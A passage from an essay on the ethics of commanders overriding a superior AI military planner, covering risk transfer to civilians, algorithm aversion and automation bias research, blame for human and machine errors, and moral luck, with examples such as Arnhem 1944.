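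Margalit and Walzer (2009), in *Israel*, replied that whether someone is a combatant matters, not her nationality. They imagined that the Lebanese group Hezbollah had captured a kibbutz, an Israeli farming community, and Israeli soldiers had to retake it. The people trapped inside might be Israelis, American supporters of Israel, American protesters against it, or Lebanese villagers Hezbollah had brought in as human shields. Margalit and Walzer thought the soldiers should accept the same risks to avoid harming them in all four cases.

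In an exchange of letters in The New York Review of Books, Kasher and Yadlin said that Margalit and Walzer had misrepresented them. They called the kibbutz example a straw man because the kibbutz was in Israel and therefore under Israel's effective control. Margalit and Walzer answered that an army would not need to attack a place it effectively controlled. Kasher and Yadlin also pointed out that Israel had made over 150,000 warning calls during its recent operation in Gaza, and denied that soldiers must also put themselves in danger. Margalit and Walzer replied that some people never leave, because they are ill or have nowhere to go, and that checking who is still there usually puts soldiers at risk.

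They did accept that a state may take special risks to rescue its own citizens, as Israel did when it freed hostages at Entebbe in 1976. But they thought citizenship stops mattering when soldiers endanger civilians by attacking. Luban likewise argues that an army has a special duty to protect its own citizens from the enemy, but that everyone has a duty not to kill innocent people, wherever they live.

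Luban uses a "risk transfer ratio" to measure how soldiers trade their own safety against that of civilians. The ratio is the extra risk that a tactic imposes on civilians, divided by the risk that it spares soldiers. He applies it to Frank Richards, a British soldier in the First World War who had to throw grenades into French cellars in case Germans were hiding there. Richards shouted a warning first so that any civilians could come out.

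In Luban's invented figures, the warning gives Richards a 50 per cent chance of death or injury if there are Germans in the cellar, but only one cellar in ten has any. His average risk is therefore 5 per cent. Without a warning, any civilians inside are certain to die or suffer injuries, so Luban puts the ratio at 20 to 1. (If the civilians' risk is also averaged over all the cellars, it is 90 per cent, and the ratio is 18 to 1.)

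Luban thinks soldiers' and civilians' lives have equal worth, so soldiers may not use a tactic that kills more extra civilians than the number of soldiers it saves. The shelling at the river would pass that test, since it would kill 15 extra civilians and save 20 soldiers, a ratio of 0.75. But he also thinks the honour of their profession requires soldiers to accept more danger than the test does, short of suicidal danger, to spare civilians from their own weapons. He would therefore probably reject the shelling.

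He considers the objection that soldiers' lives count for more because the army needs them to win. He replies that an army may order soldiers to their deaths because they are military assets, so it can't also cite their value as assets to justify putting their safety first. This doesn't fully answer Kasher and Yadlin's soldier, who wants to know why he should face more danger for a stranger. The best answer is that the stranger is in danger because of the soldier, and she did not conscript him.

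### A limit on new military technology

Simpson and Müller set a stricter condition, which would rule out the shelling. They say an army may use autonomous weapons only if non-combatants' risk of unjust death is lower than it would be if the army fought with people alone, and as low as technology allows. The army therefore may not make its own soldiers safer by putting non-combatants in more danger. Their condition is about weapons, but it makes equal sense for planning software, which can move risk onto civilians just as easily.

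The condition doesn't require that everyone benefit equally. Simpson and Müller compare autonomous weapons to a dam that protects a valley from floods. The dam might collapse, which is a new danger to the villagers, but they still benefit if they are less likely to drown than before. In a variation on Lenman's example, one policy eliminates the risk for half the population and halves it for the rest. Simpson and Müller would accept this policy unless another could save as many lives while spreading the risk evenly. Always insisting on equality would mean refusing to make some people safer whenever it was impossible to help everyone.

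Simpson and Müller's defence works because everybody's risk falls, but a lower civilian total doesn't guarantee that every civilian's risk falls. Suppose there are two villages of 1,000 people on the far bank. Under the staff's plan, 18 people are expected to die in the eastern village and 2 in the western one. The AI's plan moves the crossing west, which changes the expected deaths to 2 in the eastern village and 10 in the western one. Expected civilian deaths fall from 20 to 12, but the western villagers' risk is five times as high. They could object as the 50 soldiers did, and they never agreed to serve in an army. To be consistent, Simpson and Müller should apply their condition to each group of civilians as well as to civilians as a whole.

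### Overriding a plan because it is unfair

A commander can believe every figure in the AI's plan and still reject it as unfair. Further testing might persuade a commander who doubts the AI's forecasts, but it would not make a 60 per cent risk for 50 soldiers any fairer. To defend an override on grounds of unfairness, she has to show who would bear the extra danger and why they shouldn't have to, whereas if she distrusted the forecasts she would need evidence that the plan contains a mistake.

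Someone who only adds up lives would never allow an override for this reason. A strict ex ante contractualist would require an override if the 50 were particular people, but not if a fair draw had yet to choose them. On the more moderate view that large burdens deserve extra weight, the commander may sometimes reject the plan with the fewest deaths, so she has no unconditional duty to adopt it. But she can reject the AI's plan on this ground only if it would make somebody worse off than the staff's plan would. If the AI's plan gave 950 soldiers a 1 per cent risk and the other 50 a 4 per cent risk, it would be unequal but safer for everyone than the staff's plan, so rejecting it would help nobody.

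Her case at the river is strongest if only those 50 soldiers can do the job and there is no time to ask for another plan. She could then tell each of the 950 that reducing his risk from 5 per cent to 1 per cent would have meant raising someone else's from 5 per cent to 60 per cent. She would find it harder to justify her choice to the civilians, because the staff's plan is expected to kill eight more of them, and they have no reason to die for fairness between soldiers.

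If she has time, she should therefore try to change the AI's plan before rejecting it. The plan that limits each soldier's risk to 12 per cent would largely meet the 50 soldiers' complaint, and if it kept expected civilian deaths at 12, the civilians would be no worse off. Adopting it would still be an override, because it materially changes the AI's recommendation, but it would leave far fewer people with a serious complaint than the staff's plan would.

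## How people assign blame for human and machine errors

A commander may override the AI because she doubts its forecasts or thinks its plan unfair. She may also be showing what psychologists call algorithm aversion, a common tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err, even when it errs less than a person. If it causes most overrides, a commander's unease is weak evidence that the AI's plan is bad. The people who judge her afterwards may share this tendency, and she may choose her plan with their judgment in mind.

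### Giving up on a better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with nearly 2,400 people. In three of them, participants used application data to predict how well business students had done, and a statistical model made predictions from the same data. In most of the experiments, depending on their group, participants first saw how the model had performed, how a person had performed, both or neither. They then chose whether the model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus.

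The human forecasts contained 15 to 29 per cent more error than the model's. In the other two experiments, where people ranked American states by their number of airline passengers, their error was 90 to 97 per cent larger than the model's. Yet participants who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. The 741 people who saw both sets of results were among the least likely to bet on the model, even though 83 per cent of them had seen it do better. Seeing a person's mistakes did not make participants significantly less likely to choose the person.

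This hardly seems like good judgement, since the participants had no information that the model lacked and their choice cost them money. The business-school model did look unimpressive, coming within five percentiles of the right answer less than a fifth of the time, but seeing the airline model perform also made participants less willing to use it, even though its predictions were far better than theirs.

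Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, seemed to find the opposite. In one experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph and then read that either an algorithm or a group of people had estimated it at 163 pounds. Those who thought the figure came from an algorithm moved their guesses 45 per cent of the way towards it on average, and the others moved theirs 30 per cent. In another experiment, 88 per cent of participants preferred an algorithm's estimate to a stranger's, though only 66 per cent preferred it to their own.

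The two papers are compatible, because Logg and colleagues' participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. Before Dietvorst and colleagues' participants saw the model's results, they also tended to choose it or were indifferent. People seem fairly willing to trust an algorithm at first, but less willing once they have seen it err or when the alternative is their own judgement. Both conditions apply to a commander who has watched the AI fail in exercises and whose own staff wrote the other plan.

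Logg and colleagues also compared 70 American national-security professionals with 301 members of the public. Everyone estimated the weight in the photograph and made three forecasts about business and politics. The public gave more weight to advice when it came from an algorithm, whereas the professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, which made them less accurate overall. Ignoring the advice would have helped on one forecast, where the advice put the chance of sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of 2016 at 12 per cent and the sanctions came on 29 December. Like these professionals, some officers who resist AI may be resisting advice in general, and a commander who dismisses the AI's plan might also dismiss a visiting general's.

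### When people prefer the machine

Later reviews have examined when each reaction occurs. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) pooled 163 studies with 82,078 participants. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than humans and saw no need to tailor the decision to an individual. In all other cases they preferred humans, by 0.50. A difference of 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), which covers two decades of experiments on consumers, found a smaller average aversion of 0.21. It argues that resistance to AI depends heavily on context, changes quickly and often results from how researchers study it.

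A superior AI strategist would meet the first condition for appreciation if officers believed the evidence that it was superior. Knowing an AI's record does seem to change people's minds. In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reanalysed experiments that had seemed to show that patients always want a human. Patients preferred the human only when both had equally good records, and clearly preferred the AI when they knew it had done better. The second condition is harder to meet, because a commander who believes that no two battles are alike will think every plan needs tailoring.

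*People Avoid Algorithms (and Other People) After Seeing Them Make Blatant Mistakes*, by Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman, reports four experiments on errors that even a novice can confidently recognise. These errors put people off an algorithm more than equally large errors that were harder to spot. They put people off human advisers in much the same way, so part of what looks like prejudice against machines may be a general reaction to obvious mistakes. This is a problem for an AI strategist whose best plans look like elementary errors. An officer who sees it send a tank into a town without infantry may stop trusting the system, even if the plan would have worked.

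People's reluctance to follow AI advice matters because they do not seem to reject mainly the bad advice. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) summarises a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 74 studies that compared people, AI and the two together on the same task. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The second result suggests that people spoiled more good answers than they corrected bad ones. Whether the AI explained itself did not account for this pattern.

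The tasks included classifying images and predicting house prices, and people doing them may seldom have had useful information that the AI lacked. The results therefore count against a commander who overrides the AI because its plan seems odd, but much less against one who knows, as the AI does not, that the enemy has mined the ford. Antoniou (2025), in *Understanding the Source of Algorithmic Aversion*, separates people who avoid an algorithm because they think it less able from people who just dislike choosing one. More evidence could persuade the first kind of commander, but the second would be putting her soldiers at greater risk because of a personal dislike.

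Armies could address both. *Interaction Context is Key* (2025) pooled 32 experiments on ways to reduce algorithm aversion and found a modest overall effect of 0.23. An army could also use Logg and colleagues' method by giving commanders two plans in an exercise, sometimes with the labels switched. If a commander chose based on the label instead of the plan, she would learn something about her own judgement without putting anyone at risk.

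### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the opposite error. French and Lindsay (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision-Making*, describe a flight-simulator study from the 1990s by the psychologist Linda Skitka and colleagues. Some participants had a computer aid they knew was fallible and instruments they knew were completely accurate. When the aid failed to announce a problem, they noticed it 59 per cent of the time, while participants without the aid noticed 97 per cent of the same problems.

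People also follow bad advice when better information is in front of them. In a small NASA simulation from 1992, an automated checklist suggested shutting down one engine while the ordinary instruments showed worse damage to the other. Three-quarters of the crews with the automated checklist shut down the engine it suggested, compared with a quarter of those with a paper checklist. Recordings suggested that the crews with the automated checklist discussed less information before acting.

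French and Lindsay see the same habit in the USS Vincennes disaster of 1988. By their account, the ship's radar system misidentified an Iranian airliner as a fighter, and none of the 18 people in the command crew disagreed, although the aircraft was broadcasting civilian signals. The ship shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. A disaster during a naval confrontation can have many causes, so the simulator studies are better evidence of how automation affects attention. French and Lindsay conclude that AI should generate options for commanders and leave the decision to them, but that would help little if commanders took the first option without checking it.

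Automation bias and algorithm aversion can affect the same officer at different times. She may stop checking the AI while it seems to work, then refuse to use it after one obvious failure. In the earlier example of 100 decisions, the AI alone was right in 15 disagreements and the commander alone in five. Suppose inattention let her catch only one of those five AI mistakes, and aversion made her reject six of the AI's 15 successes. She would get 85 decisions right, about what she could expect from tossing a coin at every disagreement, compared with 90 if she had always followed the AI.

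### Who gets the blame

People seem to hold machines to the moral standards they apply to humans. Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz (2017), in *AI in the Sky*, ran three surveys about a military dilemma. An AI, an autonomous drone or a human drone pilot could launch a missile at a terrorist compound and risk killing a child, or cancel the strike and risk a terrorist attack. Malle and Scheutz (2021) review such research in *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?* and conclude that many people are willing to judge artificial agents morally and want them to make the same decisions as humans.

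If so, the public does not generally consider a plan wrong just because a machine proposed it. But people can want the same decision from two agents and still blame them differently when it goes badly, because blame also depends on what each agent knew and could have done. The strike dilemma also differs from the river case, where one plan is safer for both soldiers and civilians.

Awad and Levine (2020) studied a situation closer to the commander's, in which a person and a machine share control. Participants read stories about cars with a main driver and a second driver who could intervene. Either driver could be a human or a machine, and a pedestrian died in every story. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both were at fault. Participants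 rated each driver's blame and causal responsibility from 0 to 100.

When only one driver made a mistake, that driver got most of the blame, with no reliable difference between human and machine drivers. When both made mistakes, participants blamed the human more than the machine. The gap was about 17 points in each of the first two studies (786 and 382 participants), 11 points in a later study (375 participants), and only 2.6 points in the largest (2,000 participants), so the direction of the gap is better established than its size. The machine also received less blame when it had a human partner. Its blame score for a fatal error was 76 when it drove alone, but 60 when it was the main driver and a human was supposed to be watching.

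A commander with an AI planner resembles the second driver. If she overrides a sound plan and people die, she has wrongly swerved. If she follows a bad plan, she has failed to intervene. Awad and Levine's statistical models imply the following scores for a human in that position:

| The human second driver's mistake | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongly overrode a driver who was right | 85 | 82 |
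| Failed to correct a driver who was wrong | 76 | 68 |

On these figures, people blame a harmful override 9 to 14 points more than a harmful failure to override. Both scores are high, and a commander who follows the AI cannot expect the blame to fall on the AI instead. In a chapter on responsibility for civilian harm, Kate Devitt of the University of Queensland fears that society will punish the human operators of military AI while those who created and deployed it face little accountability. She calls these operators "moral crumple zones" because they absorb the blame for a system's failure as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

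### What a commander has reason to fear

Suppose two commanders have to take similar towns. One follows the AI's plan, sends a tank in first and loses 40 soldiers. The other rejects a similar plan, follows the manual and loses 60. If nobody outside headquarters knows what the AI forecast, the first commander has to explain a bizarre decision, while the second seems unlucky. If an inquiry publishes the forecasts and the AI's record, the second has to explain why she rejected a plan that would probably have saved lives.

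Some evidence supports the first commander's fear. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research from 2013 in which people judged professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from another person. The work on blatant mistakes suggests that a failed plan will look worse if it also looked foolish beforehand. A cautious officer might therefore choose the conventional plan even if she expected it to kill more people.

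But the evidence better supports the second commander's fear, at least once the AI's advice and record are public. Awad and Levine's participants gave the most blame to the driver who overrode a sound decision. In the mock-juror studies, doctors who rejected unusual AI advice in favour of standard care gained no clear protection. Following conventional practice may be a poor defence when the machine's recommendation is on record.

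In these experiments, members of the public judged drivers and doctors, but a commander's career depends largely on other officers. If her superiors discount outside advice as heavily as the professionals in Logg and colleagues' study did, they may forgive an override that the public would condemn. The experiments also did not compare a smaller loss under a strange plan with a larger one under a conventional plan. The results give an army reason to expect pressure both to follow the AI and to override it, and to test which is stronger among its own officers before it decides what to publish.

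If an army kept the AI's forecasts secret, commanders could reject good plans without anyone noticing. But publishing the forecasts only after an override had gone wrong would push commanders towards always following the AI, as would requiring them to justify only their overrides.

### When judging machines more harshly is justified

These experiments describe how people react, and people may have good reasons for treating human and machine errors differently. For example, a flaw in a shared AI system may affect every headquarters at once, whereas a tired planner's mistake usually affects only her own. It can therefore be sensible to stop using the software after a mistake, even if a planner who made the same mistake would only need rest.

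A blatant mistake is also informative when there is little other evidence. Suppose an army thinks its AI is equally likely to be sound, with blatant mistakes in 2 per cent of its plans, or flawed, with blatant mistakes in 10 per cent. If the first plan contains one, the odds become five to one that the AI is flawed. But if the army has seen 200 independent plans and four contain one, the odds are about 28,000 to one that the AI is sound. An officer who gives up on it after the fourth mistake is reacting as though she had seen only the mistakes. A superior AI strategist would by definition have a long record, so the commander at the river could seldom justify her aversion by a lack of other evidence. She could still argue that the record came from a different kind of operation.

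It can also be right to blame the human more when both have failed, since she is the one who can feel remorse, explain herself and do better. But Devitt holds that a person is morally blameworthy only if she understood the situation, could have intervened and was free to make her own decision. An officer with 90 seconds to approve a plan she can't examine may meet none of these conditions, and blaming her protects whoever set that time limit. The commander at the river has had time to study both plans, so she meets all three.

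Fear of unfair blame doesn't justify her override either. She could tell the soldiers that she distrusted the bridge, but she could hardly tell them that she accepted 10.5 more expected deaths among them because following a strange plan might have ended her career. If her army would have dismissed her for following the safer plan, though, it would share responsibility for her choice, and the soldiers could direct part of their complaint at the people who made the safer plan a risk to her career.

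## Whether a commander who rejects better advice is to blame when luck decides the result

Colonel Reed and Colonel Novak each have to get 1,000 soldiers across a river. They have the same forces and evidence, and each chooses her staff's plan over the AI's because the AI's looks strange to her. Reed gets her force across with 20 dead. Novak runs into an enemy reserve that her staff had thought was probably elsewhere, and loses 320. Reed can expect a medal and Novak an inquiry, although Novak's decision was no worse than Reed's.

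In *Moral Luck*, the philosopher Thomas Nagel (1979) gave the standard account of such cases. Moral luck occurs when we judge someone for what she did even though a significant part of it depended on things she could not control. In one of his examples, a driver has neglected to have his brakes checked. If a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for her death. If no child appears, he has only a minor lapse to regret, though he was equally negligent. We believe that people are to blame only for what they can control, but also that the driver who killed a child is more to blame. Nagel thinks these beliefs conflict and that nobody has found a satisfactory solution.

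Luck makes this difference only to someone who was already at fault. A driver whose brakes were in order would feel terrible about the child, but Nagel thinks he would have no reason to reproach himself. Likewise, if Novak had rejected the AI's plan because her engineers had warned her about a bridge, she would have reason to grieve over the 320 deaths but might not owe anyone an apology. Nagel suggests that blame for negligence corresponds to the degree of fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. This can't be literally true, because it would make Novak 16 times as blameworthy as Reed and clear the negligent driver who hit nobody, whom Nagel considers slightly to blame.

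### Whether the worse result deserves more blame

Many philosophers think Reed and Novak are equally blameworthy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* (2004) traces this view to the principle that two people deserve the same moral assessment if they differ only in ways they couldn't control. On Michael Zimmerman's view, Novak is responsible for more deaths than Reed but is no more to blame. David Enoch compares such cases to a basketball coach choosing a player for the last shot of a tied game. We can judge her choice by the odds she had, whether or not the ball goes in, and those odds are a better guide than the result to how well she will choose next time. An army deciding which colonel to promote has the same reason to judge their decisions by the odds.

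Michael Moore thinks results affect how blameworthy someone is. We resent people more when they cause harm, and feel guiltier when we cause it ourselves, and he argues the best explanation is that people who cause harm really are more blameworthy. His opponents reply that we often treat a bad result as evidence of a bad decision. In experiments by Markus Kneer and Edouard Machery, people who compared two cases that differed only in their outcomes tended to blame both agents equally. People who read just one case blamed the agent more when the outcome was worse, almost entirely because they assumed the agent had been more negligent. An inquiry into Novak's crossing would also hear only one case, so it could make the same assumption.

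Nagel's best examples for the other side are decisions that put followers at risk. In 1825 the Decembrists, a group of Russian officers, persuaded their troops to revolt against the tsar. They would be heroes if they had won, but they lost, and Nagel holds them partly responsible for the terrible punishments their soldiers suffered. He thinks that whatever leaders in this position choose, they can be blamed if it turns out badly. But he says some acts are so risky that no result could make them all right, so Reed's success doesn't automatically justify her.

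Nagel was replying to Bernard Williams, whose essay on moral luck appears on the website Information Philosopher. Williams imagines that the painter Gauguin abandons his family to pursue his art, and argues that only success could justify this. The kind of failure matters too. An injury on the way to Tahiti would ruin Gauguin's project without showing that he was wrong about his talent, whereas years of bad paintings would show it. A freak flood that drowned Novak's soldiers would have revealed little about her judgement. The enemy reserve reveals more if she chose her staff's plan because she thought they understood the far bank better than the AI did.

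Williams is mainly concerned with how people can justify their choices to themselves. He says that even a successful Gauguin gains no right to have his family accept his reasons. Reed's victory likewise gives her no right to have the families of her 20 dead accept hers.

The equal-blame view seems right about how badly the two colonels decided. It also fits the idea of wronging someone, because a commander who owes her soldiers care breaches that duty as soon as she chooses the plan. But Novak has many more bereaved families to face. Williams describes a lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own, and says we would have doubts about him if he got over it too easily. We would have similar doubts about Novak if she told the families that she had been no more careless than Reed.

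### The plan that nobody carried out

Someone who thinks results matter still has to work out which results to count. Working brakes would have saved the child, but as Simpson points out, nobody sees what a rejected plan would have done. To see why this matters, suppose that the forecasts for both crossings depended on a 10 per cent chance that the enemy had a reserve nearby:

| | Soldiers' deaths with no reserve (90% chance) | Soldiers' deaths with a reserve (10% chance) | Expected deaths |
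|---|---|---|---|
| Staff's plan | 20 | 320 | 50 |
| AI's plan | 5 | 350 | 39.5 |

Neither colonel knew where the reserve was, so the AI's plan was the better choice for both. Reed won with few deaths, but 15 more people died than would have under the AI's plan. Novak's decision ended in disaster, though the AI's plan would have led to 30 more deaths. If commanders deserve blame for the difference their decisions make, Reed deserves more than Novak. An army that promoted Reed and dismissed Novak would be judging them by where the enemy happened to be.

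Simpson may overstate how little anyone can learn afterwards. An inquiry could learn from captured papers that the reserve was there, add this to the forecasts and conclude that the AI's plan would probably have gone worse. This would still be an estimate, since the enemy might have responded to a different crossing by moving the reserve differently.

### What a bereaved family could claim

Suppose that the plans use different crossing points, so that whether a soldier died under one tells us nothing about whether he would have died under the other. Under the AI's plan, each of Novak's soldiers would have faced a 35 per cent risk of being killed by the reserve. Each of the 320 bereaved families can therefore say that their soldier would probably have lived if Novak had followed the AI. About 208 of the dead would have lived, but about 238 of the 680 survivors would have died. Nobody can tell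 which survivors those are, so none of their families will thank Novak at the inquiry.

If combat immunity didn't bar their claims, each of the 320 families could show that the override probably caused their relative's death, which is what civil courts normally require. They could show this even though the override saved 30 lives on the day. In the earlier smokescreen example, no family could meet that standard, because the smoke had only a 21 per cent chance of saving any one of the dead soldiers.

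Courts disagree about claims like those of the smokescreen families, in which carelessness reduced a chance of survival that was already below half. In 2005 the House of Lords rejected, by three votes to two, the claim of a man whose late cancer diagnosis had cut his chance of surviving for ten years from 42 per cent to 25. In 1983 the Supreme Court of Washington state had let a family sue over a delay that cut a patient's chance of survival from 39 per cent to 25. Courts in some American states now award damages in proportion to the lost chance. That approach would give a smokescreen family about a fifth of full damages, while the usual rule would give them nothing.

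Proportionate damages come closer to the family's moral complaint, which is that the commander reduced their relative's chance of survival, even if they can't be certain that she caused his death.

In Novak's case, even the size of that chance depends on what one knows. Based on what was known before the battle, her override reduced each soldier's chance of survival from about 96 per cent to 95. Given that the reserve was there, it raised that chance from 65 per cent to 68. The family's best complaint is that she accepted the extra percentage point of risk without a good reason. They could fairly ask her to admit this and apologise, but they couldn't fairly say that her plan turned out to be more dangerous.

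### Arnhem, 1944

In September 1944, Allied airborne troops landed in the Netherlands to seize a series of bridges, and the British 1st Airborne Division had to take the one at Arnhem. Major Brian Urquhart, the British airborne corps' intelligence chief, believed German armour was near the landing area. He asked for low-level photographs, which by his account showed tanks. The corps commander, Lieutenant General Frederick Browning, dismissed the warning, and Urquhart was soon on sick leave. Two weakened SS armoured divisions were refitting near Arnhem. Of roughly 10,000 Allied soldiers who fought north of the river, about 1,500 died and more than 6,000 became prisoners.

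Cornelius Ryan's book *A Bridge Too Far* and the film based on it made Urquhart famous as the man who had seen the disaster coming. Sebastian Ritchie, an RAF historian, later studied a surviving photograph that was probably one of Urquhart's and concluded that its tanks were older models from a training unit, not those of the SS divisions. If he is right, Browning's reaction to the photographs looks much more reasonable. But Browning may still have had good warning, because intercepted German messages and reports from the Dutch resistance also pointed to SS armour in the area.

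Hindsight distorts the story in Urquhart's favour. Armoured divisions really were near Arnhem, so people easily assume that his photographs revealed them. If the British had taken and held the bridge, histories might now cite the same photographs as an example of an anxious officer making too much of a few old tanks. A verdict on Browning should depend on everything he knew before the landings, which would have been the same whether the operation succeeded or failed.

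No one knows, either, what heeding the warning would have achieved. Browning might have pressed for more anti-tank guns, different landing zones or cancellation, and each would have had drawbacks. Fog in England delayed reinforcements, and many of the division's radios worked badly, so a force better prepared for tanks might still have lost.

Browning had an excuse that Reed and Novak lack. Urquhart was one officer with a worrying interpretation of the evidence, and nobody had measured how often he was right. A superior AI strategist would have a tested record, so a commander who rejected its advice would know beforehand that she was probably making a mistake.

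### Soldiers who came home unharmed

Most of Reed's soldiers returned unhurt, and they may never learn that there was a safer plan. Lazar (2017), in *Risky Killing*, offers a reason to think Reed wronged them too, though he mainly discusses people who die. In his example, Allie, a demolition worker, blows up a building and kills Bruce, who was trapped inside. Lazar argues that Allie wrongs Bruce more seriously if she thought there was an 80 per cent chance that someone was inside than if she thought it was 1 per cent.

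One of Lazar's reasons is respect. If Allie goes ahead with the demolition at an 80 per cent risk of killing someone, she treats avoiding a death as worth at most 1.25 times the profit. At a 1 per cent risk, she could value it at up to 100 times the profit. The other reason is security, which he understands as being safe from wrongful harm without relying on luck. He imagines that Charlie is exposed to the same risk as Bruce but survives by luck. Allie has violated only Bruce's right to life, but she has damaged both men's security. Those who survive Reed's decision could complain, as Charlie could, that she left more of their safety to luck than she had to.

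Philosophers disagree about whether risk is itself a harm. Claire Finkelstein argues that exposing someone to a risk makes her worse off even if nothing happens, while Stephen Perry denies it. The sceptic can ask what an unhurt soldier has lost if he never hears about the AI's plan. Lazar would say that the soldier had less control over his life and that his commander cared less about his safety than she should have. But a survivor doesn't have to show that he was harmed to have a complaint. In Smith's example, the victim of Russian roulette is asleep and seems to have been wronged without losing anything.

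Lazar's account judges people by the risk they believe they are taking. If Allie hears a human cry in central London and sincerely takes it for a bushbaby, she is being very stupid, but he would still judge her by the low risk she thinks she is taking. On this view, a commander who sincerely believes her staff's plan is safer shows her soldiers no disrespect by choosing it. She clearly does disrespect them if she believes the AI but overrides it to protect her career. The view seems too lenient to a commander who trusts her staff only because she never looked at the AI's record, since not bothering to look also shows a lack of care for the people at risk.

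The argument fits the civilians better than the soldiers, because Lazar is concerned with killing innocent people and the soldiers mostly die from enemy fire. However, if Allie thinks the building is probably occupied when nobody could have been inside, Lazar considers her blameworthy but says she has wronged no one. The same would be true of a commander who needlessly shelled a village she thought was full of people, if everyone had left for good a week before.

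### Whether approving the system moves the blame

Simpson argues that once an army has approved an AI for operations, a commander who uses it as directed is not to blame if its plan goes badly. The commander has to confirm that the system suits the situation, but can then do little except accept its plan. Responsibility falls mainly on those who authorised the system and regulate its use, although there may be no one to blame if they did their work properly. The commander also loses any claim to praise. Simpson expects a "post-heroic era" in which no general earns a reputation like Nelson's or Patton's.

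He says little about overrides, but his argument implies that an override moves much of the blame back to the commander. She escapes blame by using the system as the army directed, and Reed and Novak gave up that protection when they rejected the AI's plan because it looked strange. They also regained the chance of praise, which might tempt an ambitious officer to override the AI just to build her reputation.

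But the institutions that approved the system still bear some of the blame. If their guidance tells commanders to reject a plan when they find good evidence of a mistake, a commander who does so is also using the system as directed. And if the institutions never showed her how the AI's surprising plans had turned out in the past, they share the blame for a foolish override.

Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, would not shift blame away from the commander so easily. He points out that a US Navy captain can lose her command over a collision while she was asleep, because she is responsible for how her crew works when she isn't there. He worries that leaders will use AI as a "moral car wash", treating violence as something the system authorised instead of something they chose. But he doesn't think a commander avoids blame by refusing AI. If she knowingly relies on a less discriminating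 human process when a rigorously constrained AI could spare civilians, she accepts avoidable harm for the sake of her own "moral safety".

Simpson and Filler are partly talking about different things, because a commander may have to answer for following the AI, by explaining why she thought it suited the operation, and still deserve no blame when its plan fails. Simpson himself describes an operator who must hold down a button while a weapon engages 1,000 targets in five seconds, and he thinks holding her liable for the weapon's mistakes would be exploitative. Reed and Novak can't make the same excuse, because they had time to study both plans.

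An audit trail of the commander's reasons and the information the AI had would make her reasons easier to judge. Filler stresses that such a record is evidence for holding a commander to account and doesn't absolve her. It would also protect Novak from being judged in hindsight, because she could prove that her staff had put the chance of a reserve at only 10 per cent. A similar record from 1944 might have settled what Urquhart's photographs showed and why Browning dismissed them.

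But an army that reviewed its records only after disasters would find Novak's weak reason for overriding the AI and miss Reed's identical one. To catch both, it would also have to review a sample of overrides that ended well, preferably by having officers judge them before learning the result.
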